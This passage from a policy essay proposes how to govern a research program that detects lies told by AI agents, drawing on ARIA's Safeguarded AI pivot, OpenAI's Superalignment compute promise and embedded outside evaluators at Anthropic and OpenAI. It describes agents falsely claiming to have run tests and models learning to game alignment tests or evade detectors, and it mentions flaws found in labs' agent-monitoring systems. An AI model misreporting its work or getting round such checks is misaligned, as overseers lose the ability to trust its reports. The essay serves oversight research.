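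ARIA's program is easier to judge because the agency has explained its changes of plan. *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools for proving that a system is safe, AI systems that would use the tools, and trials in settings such as power grids. *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* offered a single £18 million grant for the second part.

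In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the competition for that grant. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes how this happened. The program director, David Dalrymple, had come to think that the agency would probably choose no team, because ordinary AI models would soon be able to do the work. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed. ARIA later also dropped the second phase of the trials, let the first-phase projects finish, and turned to cybersecurity.

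ARIA did well to publish its reasons and name an assumption that had failed, namely that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. It also did well to move the £18 million into the mathematical tools, so Dalrymple could admit that the plan was obsolete without losing the budget.

The new direction deserved more outside scrutiny. The original program was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematical checks. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement has become less likely, so the program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with verified software. The program announced its new mission openly, so the change looks like a justified reorientation. But it also moves the program toward a problem with faster feedback, which Dalrymple gave as one of his reasons, and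 toward a field in which ARIA's current chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, once led a DARPA program. Ammann had helped run the program since before it began, so she already had some loyalty to the original idea when she took over.

### A mission and a route for the deception program

The foundation could write its mission like this:

> By December 31, 2029, a detector from this program will catch at least half of the lies that AI agents tell in ordinary use, with no more than one false alarm per 1,000 honest answers. At least one company that builds leading models will have used it in deciding whether to release a model. An evaluator paid by the foundation will test the detector on models released in 2029. Only the foundation's board may change these terms, and only after publishing its reasons.

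A lie here means a statement that the agent's own records contradict, such as a claim to have run a test that the logs show it never ran. Some of these statements will be honest mistakes, so two people should independently read each record before counting the statement as a lie.

The limit on false alarms matters because lies may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 answers, a detector that catches half the lies finds 50. If it also gives one false alarm per 100 honest answers, it raises 999 false alarms. Only about 5 percent of its warnings are then correct, compared with 98 percent in a laboratory test where half the answers are lies. If it instead gave one false alarm per 1,000 honest answers, a third of its warnings in ordinary use would be correct, which is enough to make them worth checking.

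The route from the research to lower risk has five steps:

1. The detector catches lies that researchers have trained a model to tell.
2. It catches lies that nobody planted.
3. It still works on the next generation of models.
4. A company changes a decision because of what it finds.
5. The company's fix makes the model more honest, and not just better at avoiding the detector.

Each step could fail visibly. The fifth is the easiest for researchers to forget, because it happens after their work is done. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the same worry about the alignment tests that companies already report, since outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests.

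The case for writing all this down rests on the histories of cancer and fusion research, and nobody has compared similar programs with and without a written route. But the work would take a few weeks at most, and a foundation that can't complete the list would find that out before spending £12 million.

### Choosing and validating the proxy

The teams need a measure they can use every week. The obvious choice is to test on planted lies, which a model has been trained to tell on command, because researchers know exactly which answers are false and can produce thousands of them. But such a model may differ internally from one that lies for its own reasons, and it may also recognize the test.

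The foundation should therefore compare each lie detector's score on planted lies with its score on lies that arise in ordinary use. Each team would record the first score before seeing the second, and test the detectors that scored badly on planted lies as well as those that scored well. Unlike trying failed drugs on patients, testing poor detectors takes only computer time.

With 30 detectors and an observed correlation of 0.6, the true correlation could be from about 0.3 to 0.8. With 200 detectors, the range would narrow to about 0.5 to 0.7. The teams could probably build 200 variants within a year, but variants of one method tend to succeed and fail together, so the range would actually be wider. If the observed correlation is below 0.3 at month 12, the foundation should stop using planted lies to compare teams.

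Validation is the decision here with the best evidence, which comes from the NCI's comparison of results in mice and in patients. But unplanted lies are also a proxy, because people can catch them today while the logs are readable, and the program ultimately aims to catch lies that people could not find themselves.

### Stop rules, and the view from month 18

Before awarding any grants, the foundation would agree on three more rules:

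- If no team's detector catches 40 percent of unplanted lies by month 18, the foundation will stop paying for further work on planted lies and end the two weakest teams.
- If a company builds a better detector itself, the program will stop building detectors and only test them.
- Any change to a milestone needs a written reason, and the reviewers will see it within a month.

The second rule follows ARIA's example. Ending two teams at month 18 would save £1.5 million, which the manager could spend on collecting more records or funding a new approach. The evidence for such rules is modest, since ARPA-E's records don't show that programs with strict milestones achieve more.

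Suppose the program's figures then look like this, with every detector held to one false alarm per 1,000 honest answers:

| | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted lies caught by the best detector | 71% | 88% | 96% |
| Unplanted lies caught by the best detector | 30% | 34% | 33% |
| Papers published so far | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| Share of the teams' spending on unplanted lies | 40% | 25% | 10% |
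| Teams testing on the newest models | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The manager's report would probably begin with the 96 percent figure. Nobody has decided to abandon the mission. One team replaced a milestone on unplanted lies with one on planted lies because companies were slow to share their records. Three other teams made the same change because the planted test was familiar and journals asked for results on it. Each reason seems sensible on its own, so the pattern is visible only in the complete list of changes.

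The second row by itself would not prove drift. If each test used 300 lies, a rise from 30 to 33 percent could easily be chance, but even then the hard problem might only need more time. The fourth row is stronger evidence because it shows spending on that problem falling by three quarters. Slow progress with steady effort would suggest that the problem is difficult, but when spending falls that much, it suggests that the teams have replaced the problem with an easier one.

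The manager should get a chance to reply with a new forecast, such as 45 percent by month 24, and a plan that moves the money back. The foundation should still end the two weakest teams, because it agreed to that rule before anyone knew which teams those would be.

### Who reviews the program

The foundation's board should choose the reviewers before the first grant. It might pick three specialists, someone who approves model releases, and someone who investigates AI incidents. None should hold a grant from the program or work for a company whose models the program tests. Each would need perhaps 15 paid days a year, access to the rejected proposals, and private interviews with the teams. The board would publish its response to their report within 60 days.

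The Zinder report on the NCI's virus program is fairly good evidence that outside reviewers can change who awards the money, but poor evidence that they can restore a mission.

A three-year term for the manager has little downside here because the program lasts three years anyway. A foundation with a ten-year program would have no good evidence for insisting on a three-year term.

### Room for theory

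These demands could stifle exploratory theory. A theorist might ask what it means for a neural network to believe something, since lie detection seems to depend on the network having beliefs to hide. The answer could show that all six teams are measuring the wrong thing. But the theorist could not promise a detection rate by month 18, and might have nothing to show for years. Milestones would recreate the streetlight effect by pushing the theorist toward whatever produces numbers.

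The best reply is to protect a share of the budget and spend it under different rules. In the example, £1.8 million would support five people at £120,000 a year for all three years, with no milestones. A separate panel would choose the recipients. Applicants would say which step of the route their question bears on, because NIH's exploratory grants went largely to familiar genes when nobody asked for anything more specific. Each year, recipients would write two pages on what they had tried and what had failed. At the end, outside reviewers would assess whether any of the work had changed how people define or test for deception.

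The share needs rules that stop the manager from spending it on detectors and stop teams that miss their milestones from drawing on it by calling their work theory.

The evidence for this is mixed, since the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's scientists had other advantages besides longer support. The 15 percent figure is a guess. The reply also doesn't help a theorist whose question has nothing to do with deception. That theorist needs a funder with a broader mission.

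### What happens in December 2029

If the detector meets its target, the program should hand it to an organization that will run and update it, and then close. The foundation should find that organization by month 24, since a detector that nobody maintains could be useless two model generations later. If the detector misses its target, the teams should publish their data and failed methods. The foundation should then weigh any request for new money against everything else it could fund.

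Neither outcome should lead to automatic renewal. By then the manager will have a staff, a reputation in the field and a list of interesting questions about honesty in AI. NASA had the equivalent of all three in 1969. Only a few case histories support deciding this early, but doing so has no downside while the program has no staff to lay off.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Laboratories have an additional problem because their alignment teams compete with products for computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured.

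Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests.

The researchers do not seem to have drifted. In their best-known experiment, a small model supervised a much larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. That is a reasonable proxy for the mission they had announced. OpenAI continued alignment research elsewhere, so breaking up the team doesn't show that it gave up the goal. But if the report about computing power is right, the company did drift, because it moved resources away from a stated mission without announcing it or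 giving reasons.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it would have later. If the company's total had doubled every year, that amount would have been only 1.25 percent of the total by 2027. Outsiders had no way to check whether the team received the promised computing power.

A laboratory that ran the deception program itself could promise the team 5 percent of its research computing each quarter, have an outside evaluator confirm the figure, and require its board to publish a reason for any cut. Publishing a percentage reveals less to competitors than publishing the absolute amount. This recommendation rests on one case, and some of the evidence for that case is anonymous, but publishing one number a quarter takes little effort.

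### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Laboratories have recently given outside evaluators more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using the model internally. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff moved in and that the company cannot veto their findings, though it can require some redactions.

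METR's recent reviews show that better access can come with less freedom to publish the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. Someone judging Anthropic's alignment research should therefore give it little credit for the low risk, just as the NCI's laboratories deserve little credit for the lung cancer deaths averted when Americans quit smoking. Limited capabilities will also provide less reassurance as models improve.

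METR saw far more when it later assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

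METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Such a change may be justified, but a threshold protects people better if someone outside the company has to accept the reasons before the company changes it.

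In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four such evaluators that November. One of them, Transluce, will do for OpenAI roughly what the outside testers would do for the deception program. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and related behavior. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes another team of six, which will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control.

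The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who said only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but judges that it doesn't meet the promise. He also quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how redactions limit its conclusions. Unlike in 2023, outsiders could compare the promise with the published terms within days.

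A board above the virus program chose the 1974 reviewers and then appointed people to check that the NCI acted on their report. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so those evaluators are less independent in one important way. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot restrain a company that can revoke METR's authority at any time, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

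METR appears to have less of a financial conflict of interest than the reviewers of 1974, who recommended grants that their colleagues stood to win. It took no payment from Anthropic for the longer assessment, although it used free access to the company's models. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so METR can financially afford to displease a company. It depends on companies mainly for access, without which it can't do its evaluations.

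In 2026 outside evaluators from METR found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, after working for about three weeks at each company. Nobody has yet shown that such evaluators can also stop a laboratory's research from drifting, and the arrangements are too new for a fair test.

A laboratory could strengthen these safeguards by letting someone else pick the evaluators, for example a government institute that assigns them and pays them from a fund that all the companies contribute to. It should also decide beforehand what it will do about a bad finding. If it ran the deception program, it could commit to delaying a release whenever its agents lie in more than one answer in 1,000, and let the evaluator decide whether a model has exceeded that rate.
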